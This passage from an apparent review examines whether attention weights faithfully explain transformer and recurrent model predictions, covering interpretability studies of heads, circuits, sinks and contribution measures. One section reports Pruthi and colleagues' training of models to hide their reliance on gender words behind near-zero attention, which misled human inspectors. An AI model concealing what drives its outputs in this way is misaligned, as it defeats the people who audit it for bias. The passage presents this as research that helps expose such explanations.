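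The effect of equalising attention weights varied widely between tasks. When Vashishth and colleagues trained an IMDb classifier with equal weights, its accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 90.7%. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, the same change lowered accuracy by 41.8 points from 75.7%. For an English–German translation model, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 10.4 points from 31.3. The score fell by 29.4 points when they trained the model normally and equalised the weights only afterwards.

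In the SNLI model, the final layer receives only a weighted sum over the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the answer only by setting the weights. When the weights are made equal, the second sentence no longer affects the answer, and accuracy drops to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. This drop shows that the weights affect the output, but they do so partly by carrying information about the second sentence. It doesn't show that the word with the largest weight was the reason for the answer.

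Vashishth and colleagues ran a narrower test that is more useful here. They repeated Serrano and Smith's comparison, removing either the most heavily weighted input or a random one. For single texts, the two removals had similar effects even when the weights differed considerably. For paired texts and translation, removing the most heavily weighted input changed the output substantially more than removing a random one. This is probably the best evidence in the dispute that large weights can reflect which inputs the model uses, and it comes from tasks in which the model has to look something up.

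They also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the words usually looked relevant, both for film reviews and for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. Shuffling the weights made the top three words look irrelevant in both tasks, but the film classifier's accuracy fell only from 91% to 84%, while the question-answering model's fell from 98% to 24%. The words the original weights highlighted therefore looked about equally relevant in a model that barely needed its weights and in one that depended on them.

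### Faithful or merely convincing?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A judge who sees a risk score with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because a person who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

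Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that models can be trained to give almost no attention weight to words they rely on. In one task, BERT, an early transformer from Google, classified the sentiment of a film review that came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Without the review, its accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. The training reduced the largest weight any head gave the review from 96.2% to about 0.001%, yet accuracy stayed above 90%.

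Pruthi and colleagues also found some of the ways models used words that had little attention weight. One BiLSTM classified biographies by gender, a task they had designed so that the pronouns determined the answer. When they set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero, the model was still right more than 99% of the time, because its encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring states. A model without connections between states had learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights.

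In one study, three graduate students looked at highlighted words from models that predicted whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. These models relied on gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw the altered weights. They rated the highlights from the altered weights almost as trustworthy as those from ordinary attention, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00.

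These results show that a tiny weight doesn't prove the model ignored the content at that position. For access, this matters as much as the failures of large weights, because anyone who searches only the heavily weighted positions could miss content that the output depends on. But ordinary models aren't trained to hide what they use, so we can't tell from these results how often small weights are misleading in practice.

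Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests in the dispute to assumptions that few of the papers stated. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are evidence against attention as explanation if similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models are evidence against it if two models that always give the same predictions must reason alike. The second assumption looks especially doubtful, since two classifiers can surely reach the same verdict on a film through different reasoning. Tests that erase words assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is false for redundant sentences.

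They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere, so one can nearly always find a counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view, and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation it tests. The graded view reduces much of the disagreement. Attention weights were fairly faithful for encoders that don't mix information between words. They were poor for recurrent classifiers of single texts, but much better for tasks with two texts.

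### Why not measure influence directly?

Bastings and Filippova thought the argument had gone on long enough. Most people who used attention as an explanation wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and other methods already existed for exactly that. One multiplies the gradient at each word by the word's own input vector:

importance of a word = (gradient of the output at that word) · (vector of that word)

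Another method deletes a word from the input and measures how the output changes. Such methods typically follow the computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along the way, where the vectors already mix information from different words. Bastings and Filippova also noted that if researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, they might as well use the gradients.

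These methods have their own faults. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, which may itself change the output. The methods also can't fully answer questions about access, because they attribute an effect to a whole word and not to one of its contents. But they are a better starting point than attention for showing that an input influenced an output. Bastings and Filippova regard studying what attention does inside a model as a separate and worthwhile aim.

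### A defence from information theory

Late in the dispute, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) defended attention as explanation in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They ranked each text's hidden states by attention weight and grouped states of the same rank across the dataset. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing the states reduces uncertainty about the output. If attention works as its users hope, the first-ranked states should have the highest mutual information with the output.

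They often did for a BiLSTM with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small network. A version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top ranks averaged 0.92. The correlation fell by at most 0.09 under adversarial training of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter had used. This fits the suspicion that the states an adversarially trained model weights heavily are informative about its own output, even when the words at those positions look irrelevant.

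There are two reasons not to extend this result to access. First, transformers use dot-product attention, and the dot-product version in this study averaged only 0.45. Second, mutual information doesn't measure use. A hidden state can reveal a lot about the output because both reflect the same words, even if the final layer doesn't use that state. Wen and colleagues also averaged over whole datasets, so the correlation could be high even if the top-ranked state had no effect in many individual texts. They acknowledge that they tied the output only to the states that enter the attention layer, and that linking it to the original input would take further work.

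### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The 2019 numbers come from classifiers with a single attention layer, so they don't transfer directly to language models, which have many heads and a residual stream. In early work on transformers, Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and a translation model, and performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Transformers therefore do depend on their attention weights. But shuffling whole layers disrupts many things at once, so we can't tell from the drop whether the most heavily weighted position in any one head mattered more than the rest.

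More recent work on transformers has mostly kept the distinctions drawn in the dispute and dropped its slogans. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) accepts that attention weights do not directly determine what each input contributes to the output, but holds that they carry explanatory information. It therefore uses them as part of a method based on Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among the inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention patterns without intervening can't establish what a model uses. It defines an explanation as faithful if removing the components marked as important harms performance in proportion.

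*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies that requirement to the text-generating models GPT-2, OPT and two sizes of LLaMA 3.2, which have between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. It confirms that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention to other positions, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the direction predicted beforehand. In Jain and Wallace's test with shuffled weights, the output was expected to change, but no direction was predicted.

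## Is the content that wins the match the content that gets passed on?

The tests in the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions treated each position as a single unit. Researchers have since analyzed individual transformer heads and found that a head often gives a position a large weight because of one content there but passes on a different one.

This affects the first two premises of the argument from weight to access: that a large weight picks out a particular content and that the head delivers that content.

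### Two circuits in one head

Elhage and colleagues make the separation exact by multiplying a head's matrices together in pairs. Let x be the vector at the receiving position, such as "ran", and y the vector at a position it can draw on, such as "spider". Apart from the scaling, the head computes:

score of y's position = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

what y's position adds = weight × (W_O W_V) y

Here W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the query, key, value and output matrices, and the raised T swaps rows and columns so that the first line gives a single number. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the core of the query-key circuit, which sets the weights, and W_O W_V is the core of the output-value circuit, which determines what content gets passed on. The two products share no matrices, so training can make them sensitive to quite different parts of y.

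Suppose each vector has two entries, one for how animal-like the word is and one for grammatical number (1 for singular, −1 for plural). The query-key circuit reads only the first entry, and the output-value circuit copies only the second. If "spider" is (2, 1), it gets a score of 2. With scores of 1 for "ran" and 0 for "the", its weight is 0.67, as before, and its position adds 0.67 to the number entry at "ran". If we change the word to "spiders", or (2, −1), the weight stays at 0.67 but the position now adds −0.67. If we change it to "table", or (0, 1), the weight falls to 0.21 and the position still passes on that the noun is singular, but less strongly, because the animal entry affects only the weight.

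The split has side effects in real models. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends to "keep", and its output-value circuit has the same effect whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

### Matching on one token and copying the next

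The best-known natural example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in small two-layer models. It continues patterns, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later comes to "Aunt" again, the head predicts "Sally".

1. In the first layer, a head at "Sally" looks one token back and adds the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" computes a query from the current token.
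3. This query matches the key at "Sally", because that key reflects the information about the previous token.
4. The output-value circuit copies "Sally", which makes it more likely as the next token.

The head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, and then passes on "Sally". Both contents are at the same position, but only the information about "Aunt" explains the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues also ran these heads on random token sequences repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. This is good evidence that the match doesn't depend on which token the head copies, since any token could take the place of "Sally".

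The information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" has a narrow use. The first-layer head delivers it, and the second-layer head uses it only to set attention weights. So even a content that a model has delivered and used may be far from broadly available.

The pattern also occurs outside toy models and models that write from left to right. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines six masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. Their induction heads find the source by comparing its neighbour with the blank's neighbour. That comparison contributes between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score before the softmax, and every other term contributes less than 2.4. The head's output-value circuit then raises the probability of the token at the source position.

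In a large model, the content that is matched can differ even more from the content that is passed on. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends strongly from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The head uses the matching "ee" sound only to locate the line break, which it then copies. The large attention weight therefore doesn't show that the model passed on information about the rhyme.

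### Addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found the same division of labour in a task that requires some reasoning. They gave models short stories and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. In one story, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. Most of the details below come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

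The model labels each character, object and drink by whether it came first or second. At each drink's position, it keeps this label as an address and the drink itself as a payload. At the end of the prompt, the model builds a second copy of the label it needs, as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings back the payload, which Prakash and colleagues call a lookback.

They tested the idea with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with the one from another input. In the original story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, the characters came in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They moved the vector at the last position from the second story into the first:

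- After layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the vector contained the drink.
- Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector contained only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

The "beer" result is hard to explain unless the model matches on order and retrieves the drink in a separate step. If so, replacing "beer" with "tea" in the story should change the content that gets passed on but leave the weight on that position about the same.

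The same content can also be passed on in one step and used to win the match in the next. Before the model retrieves the drink, it matches on the labels of the character and the container and retrieves the drink's label. That label is the payload of this earlier lookback and the pointer of the next one.

These experiments replaced whole vectors, or selected parts of them, so they don't isolate the attention weights. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) does isolate them, in a task about which object is in which box. It copies only the attention weights of a group of heads from one prompt to another. If those weights determine where the model reads but don't contain the object itself, the model should retrieve the object at that place in the second prompt, not the one from the first. One group of heads fits this prediction clearly, and two others fit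 it more weakly.

### One position, many contents

A large model's residual stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often uses only 64 or 128. A head can therefore read only a small part of the information at a position, and two heads that give the same position the same attention weight may read different information from it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Several heads in one layer give substantial weight to the previous token, and a single component of the query matrix produces much of that weight. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. But the parts of the stream that the heads read from overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. This fits the idea that the heads read different parts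 of the contents of one position, but it is suggestive at best, since Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects very weak.

The token at a position can also be a poor guide to what information a head takes from that position. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while the word-copying heads attend to "ane". The model tends to collect a word's meaning at its last token, so attending to "ane" helps these heads copy the word, even though it would look like a mistake on a heat map.

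Feucht and colleagues identified what these heads pass on by moving their outputs between prompts. They took the outputs of the top 80 heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The heads had evidently carried a meaning that the model could express in another language, and an attention weight on "ane" or its equivalent could not have shown this.

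In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a real laugh, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head seems to respond when one place does not belong with another. In 185 test sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign, the country's name gave the foreign city more weight than any other city 98% of the time. The match in the Zambia text depended on the information moved to "a", not on the word itself. Such movement also makes it difficult to trace attention back to the input through many layers.

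### Which features set the score?

If a weight applies to a whole position, one remedy is to split the score behind it into parts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, each of which a person can often label by looking at the texts that activate it. Because the score multiplies the vectors at two positions, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

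score = sum over pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × fit between them) + bias and error terms

The fit comes from the head's query-key product. To find out what the head then moves, Kamath and colleagues compute a second quantity, the head loading, which measures how much a head contributes to the link between a feature at one position and a feature at another. One of its factors is the attention weight, and another comes from the output-value product.

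Splitting the attention score into its parts can show reasons for a match that can't be seen from the attention weight alone. In a text with "Aunt Sally", the heads that retrieve "Sally" at the second "Aunt" respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from these heads' query-key circuits and left the output-value circuits alone. The information needed to copy "Sally" was still there, but the model stopped copying it and predicted generic names for aunts. This is probably the clearest demonstration that content can decide the match without being what the head passes on. It also qualifies the simple account of induction, since the match in this model depends partly on the kind of word the head will copy.

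They also asked the model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that mattered for the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on that option's tokens and passed on the label "B". Weakening the feature there and adding it to another option shifted the answer.

When the question was whether a banana is yellow, two sets of heads attended from the colour to "banana". One set gave "banana" more weight when the colour fitted, and the other when it clashed. They passed on features for a plausible property or a discordant statement, not the colour or the fruit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries lowered the weight on "banana" in the first set, raised it in the second, and changed the answer from yes to no. In this case, knowing which head has the large weight is more useful than knowing which position receives it.

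The method has limits that matter here:

- It explains scores, whereas a weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A head can prefer one kind of token and fall back on another when the first is missing, and the score of the fallback token alone would not reveal this. Luger and colleagues still list this competition as unstudied in 2026, although it is the part of attention that invites the comparison with a workspace.
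- Many models add information about position inside the attention computation itself, so the features in the stream don't include it.
- The features never account for the whole vector. In the war example, the error terms hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.
- Other heads can compensate for an intervention. To change the "Aunt Sally" prediction, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed.

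Other methods avoid some of these problems. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and traces high attention scores to features that align in them. But this method also explains only why a head attends to a position, not what information it passes on from there.

### When the head's job is known

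Defenders of attention weights can reasonably reply that if we already know what a head does, its weights can show which content it delivered. An induction head with a weight of 0.9 on "Sally" is very probably copying "Sally". Elhage and colleagues accept this, and say that the weights of such a head explain the model's behaviour on a fair number of tokens.

The reply has some quantitative support. Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama-2-7b by how much its output raised the probability of a copied token, and compared this with how much attention the head gave to the position a copying head should attend to. The correlation was 0.63 for heads that copy single tokens and 0.44 for heads that copy whole words. These correlations are respectable but leave about 60% and 81% of the variation unexplained. The attention scores also accounted for the length of the value vectors, which made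 them more informative than raw weights.

Training may also make attention weights more closely related to the contents they move. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced the attention in partly trained models with its average for each pair of token types. Early in training, this didn't affect how well the models predicted text. Around the time that induction appeared, it began to make their predictions worse, and attention became correlated with the values it moved. A large weight may therefore be some evidence about the content passed on even when the head's function is unknown, though such a correlation doesn't identify that content.

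The reply works best for heads with one function, but many heads seem to have several. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it serves, after excluding attention sinks (positions that draw a large weight regardless of their content). For the median head, the best-fitting operation covers less than a quarter of the remaining attention, so knowing a typical head's main function would leave most of its weights unexplained.

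Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that earlier work had identified as helping to track the length of a line. In ordinary text, the same head also links the two halves of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the fragments of long words. When linking years, it attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the weights nor the feature pairs had revealed. Another head supports the reply better. Researchers first noticed it choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, and in other kinds of text it still seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced that this head has a single job, because they have examined only a handful of examples.

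Even in the favourable cases, most of the evidence about what a head passes on comes from something other than its attention weights. We can read a weight on "Sally" as a sign that the head passes on "Sally" because someone has examined the head's output-value circuit or patched its output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likewise uses output-value matrices, not attention weights, to look for heads that relay J-space content between positions.

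## Can a position win most of the weight and contribute almost nothing?

A head can match on exactly the content it copies and still add very little of that content to the residual stream. The attention weight only scales a vector, so if that vector is short, even a weight close to 1 adds almost nothing. This is the simplest way for the second premise to fail, and we can check for it using numbers the model already computes.

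### Measuring what each position adds

A head's output is the sum of one weighted value vector per position, so an obvious measure of a position's contribution is the length of its vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this measure for transformers. If f(x) is the vector at a position after the value and output matrices have transformed it, then

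contribution of a position = length of (weight × f(x)) = weight × length of f(x)

The second step holds because weights are never negative. Suppose the transformed vectors in the "spider" head have lengths of 0.1, 1 and 2:

| Position | Weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| ran | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| the | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

"Spider" gets two thirds of the weight but contributes the least, less than half as much as "the", which has the smallest weight.

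To find out how often real heads behave like this, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia, each made up of two paragraphs with a special separator token after each one. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that separators receive large weights in BERT, but that changing those weights did not affect its predictions of masked words. They suspected that a head puts its weight on the separator when there is no useful information for it to collect.

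The vector lengths support this. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so separators with more weight tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens every passage and −0.25 for commas and periods. For all other tokens it was only −0.06.

That last figure gives some support to reading attention weights, because it means that large weights on ordinary words don't systematically come with short vectors. But the lengths still vary. Within a head, their standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. In that head, the longest vector would contribute more with a weight of 0.09 than the shortest would with a weight of 0.67.

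In BERT, common words also seem to contribute less because their transformed vectors are shorter, not because their attention weights are lower, so a heat map of the weights would not show the effect. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its weight (0.06).

Researchers had tried to use attention weights to work out which German word corresponds to which English word, with noisy results. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested contributions on this task. They trained a German–English translation model and matched each English word to a German word, first by largest weight and then by largest contribution, and compared both sets of pairs with a human reference. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for contributions. Two older programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.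 With eight heads per layer instead of four, the gap widened, with error rates of 38.7% for weights and 26.3% for contributions. Weights did worse mainly because a special token, here the end-of-sentence marker, again received large weights but had short vectors.

A match with human alignments mostly shows that a measure is plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The case for including vector length doesn't depend on that match, because the length is part of the sum the head computes.

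### What happens after the head

The head's output is only one part of the vector that leaves the layer. The residual stream also carries forward whatever was already at the receiving position, and layer normalisation then rescales the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to both steps. They asked how much of each new vector comes from other positions:

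mixing ratio = length of the part from other positions ÷ (that length + length of the part from the position itself)

If we use attention weights alone, the average ratio for BERT is 97.1%, which would mean that nearly everything came from other positions. If we use vector lengths within the attention heads instead, the ratio is 85.2%. Including the residual connection and normalisation lowers it to 18.8%, because the vector that bypasses attention is much longer than the one attention produces, and normalisation reduces attention's share a little further.

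So a position can win most of the weight in a head, contribute most of that head's output, and still barely change the vector at the receiving position. Even when the ratio is low, the receiving position may still contain a lot of information from its context because, as Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the vector carried forward is itself a product of earlier layers. If an earlier head has already moved "the animal is a spider" to "ran", that content is now counted as part of the vector carried forward at "ran".

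Feed-forward layers are harder to include. The vector they receive at "ran" already mixes material from several words, so they can amplify one word's part and suppress another's even though they don't move anything between positions. Their activation functions prevent us from splitting the output exactly among the words. A common one turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two words contribute 2 and −1, the function receives 1 and returns 1, but applying it to each word separately gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

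In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) divided the output among the inputs using integrated gradients, which adds up each input's effect as all the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. They ranked the contributions before and after each step and scored the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. The feed-forward layers changed the ranking by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, often by strengthening links between parts of the same word or phrase.

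The next steps largely undid these changes. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the feed-forward layer was more than twice as long as the layer's output, and normalisation shrank the few dimensions in which that output was extreme. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions that normalisation scales down most, the feed-forward effect fell to 0.09 in BERT, less than half its original size, and almost to zero in GPT-2, at 0.02. The ranking of contributions therefore depends partly on where in the layer we measure it.

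### Attention sinks

BERT's separator tokens are an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks, positions that receive a large attention weight regardless of which token is there. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the phenomenon while trying to save memory. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as it writes, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory on very long texts. Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

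The content of those four tokens hardly mattered. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. They explain sinks by the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no position matches its query well. In their account, the leftover weight goes to the first tokens because every later position can attend to them.

This also explains why deleting the sink does so much damage. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and divides the remaining 0.10 among the others, deleting the first token makes the softmax multiply every other weight by ten. The head then delivers ten times as much from positions that had barely contributed. A model can therefore fail badly when it loses a position whose content it never used. Anyone who deletes heavily weighted positions to test whether their content matters has to rule out this rescaling as the cause of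 the damage.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had one on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. From the early layers on, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys were also short, which ought to lower its scores, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, which more than compensated.

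In their most informative experiment, they gave small models an extra position to attend to. The models could learn its key, but its value was fixed at zero, so it could contribute nothing. It still received a large weight in 73% of heads, where it became a sink. The first token stopped being a sink, and the models predicted text as well as before. Xiao and colleagues had earlier fixed both the key and the value at zero, and their model kept using early tokens as sinks.

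Gu and colleagues then gave the extra position a fixed value vector with a length of 1, 5 or 20. The share of heads that used it as a sink fell to 70%, 44% and 1.5% respectively, and the first token began to receive the weight again. Heads seem to learn to use this position as a sink because it contributes little, so a large weight on a sink is evidence that its contribution is small.

When they replaced the softmax with sigmoid weights, which don't have to sum to 1, sinks almost disappeared. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and prediction got slightly worse. But the sum-to-1 rule may not fully explain concentrated weights. In *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, Balasubramanian (2026) also finds them in Mamba, a recurrent model with no softmax attention, though they are weaker there and appear later.

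Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax and gave each head another way to contribute nothing. A gate multiplies each entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = head's output × sigmoid(gate matrix × vector at the receiving position)

If "ran" needs nothing from a head, the gate can close, and the head then contributes little whatever its attention weights are. With gating, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text better and scored higher on most benchmarks.

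A gated model's weights don't reflect the gate, though they look more informative because far less of the total goes to an uninformative token. With a gate of 0.01 on every entry, a head that gives "spider" a weight of 0.67 delivers 1% of what it otherwise would. To measure a contribution in such a model, we need the weight, the value vector and the gate.

### Are all sinks empty?

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a position that receives a large weight but contributes little to meaning or to the task. A sink's weight is therefore misleading by definition, but we can't identify a sink from its weight alone, because we also need to know what the position contributes.

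Some sinks do contribute. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions, and calls only such sinks "computationally active". Short value vectors aren't necessarily redundant either. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that sink values are shorter than those of other tokens but have their own structure. In its test, turning each head's output at the other positions toward the sink's value vector, while keeping the output's length fixed, improves the models' performance, which suggests that the vector's direction is meaningful.

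One way to reconcile this with the zero-value experiment is to think of a sink as a bias, a roughly fixed vector that a head adds regardless of the text. Su and colleagues list this among the main theories of what sinks do. A model trained with such a vector may perform worse without it, but later layers can't use the vector to determine whether the text was about a spider or an ant. A sink that works purely as a bias therefore affects the computation without delivering any content from the text.

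Su and colleagues describe sinks as typically low in information, such as opening markers, punctuation and patches of background in a picture. But the token itself is a poor guide to how much information its position holds, because an earlier head can move information there, as one did to the word "a" in Luger and colleagues' Zambia text. Dismissing "a" as a sink because the word means so little would miss the information that the later head was responding to.

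### Different weights, same output

The first token's weight can be misleading because its value vector is short. Weights can also be misleading when every vector is long, because different sets of weights may produce the same output. Suppose three positions have one-dimensional values of 1, 0 and 0.5. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of 0.5, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 also give 0.5. Later layers receive the same number in each case.

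In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when a text is long enough, the attention weights in real heads can change without changing the head's output. A BERT head's output has at most 64 independent dimensions. A text of 128 tokens gives the head 128 weights, so at least 64 directions of change in the weights don't affect the output. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes one of these directions. They also showed that some of the alternative sets of weights are valid, with no negative values.

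They proposed correcting for this with effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that makes no difference to the output. In BERT, this correction removed the peaks at the separator in the middle layers and at punctuation in the last few layers. This fits what Kobayashi and colleagues found with vector lengths. But for texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective attention is generally identical to the raw weights, while the vector-length measure differs from them in short texts too.

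A more serious problem is that effective attention describes what all the equivalent weightings have in common, which isn't the same as what happened on a particular run. In the small example, both sets of weights reduce to the same effective weights, 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Suppose the head's actual weights were 0, 0 and 1. The third position then supplied the whole output of 0.5, but under the effective weights, 0.4 of that 0.5 comes from the first position, whose actual weight was zero.

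As with the adversarial weights, the fact that different weights can produce the same output is a good reason not to infer the weights from the output, but a weak reason to doubt that a particular position contributed.

Later papers have narrowed the result or repaired the method. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head's own queries and keys could have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised a similar objection to weights that no model computes. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) notes that effective weights need not form valid shares (those in the example sum to 0.6) and proposes a version that does.

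### When length misleads

Vector length can also mislead, because it ignores whether vectors cancel. Suppose three positions add the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 0.5). The first two cancel, so the head's output is (0, 0.5), exactly the vector the third position added. Yet by length, the third position contributes least, at 0.5 compared with 3 for each of the others.

Cancellation can also happen between heads, when one head adds a vector from "spider" and another adds its opposite. Kobayashi and colleagues account for this by summing a position's vectors across all the heads in a layer before measuring the length. Their method still misses cancellation between vectors from different positions. It also misses cases where a later layer removes what an earlier one wrote, as Elhage and colleagues suspected some heads and neurons of doing.

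Ferrando and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2022, which Mohebbi and colleagues describe. It ranks positions by how close their vectors are to the combined output, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. In the example, the first two vectors are each 3.5 away from (0, 0.5) and the third is 0 away, so the third now ranks first. This measure accounts for the cancellation, but like the original length measure, it leaves out the feed-forward layer.

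A short vector can also matter more than a long one if later layers are more sensitive to its direction. Suppose a later neuron depends only on the second entry, which it multiplies by 100. Then a 0.5 in that entry has a large effect, while a 3 in the first entry has none. The feed-forward results give some reason to expect this in practice, since normalisation shrinks certain dimensions much more than others. A vector that is long mainly in those dimensions will lose most of its length before it reaches the next layer.

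### Keeping the weight and removing the value

Mohebbi and colleagues responded to some of these problems with a method they call Value Zeroing. To measure how much "ran" depends on "spider" in one layer, it works as follows:

1. Set the value vector at "spider" to zero in every head, but only for the computation at "ran".
2. Leave all queries and keys alone, so the weights stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
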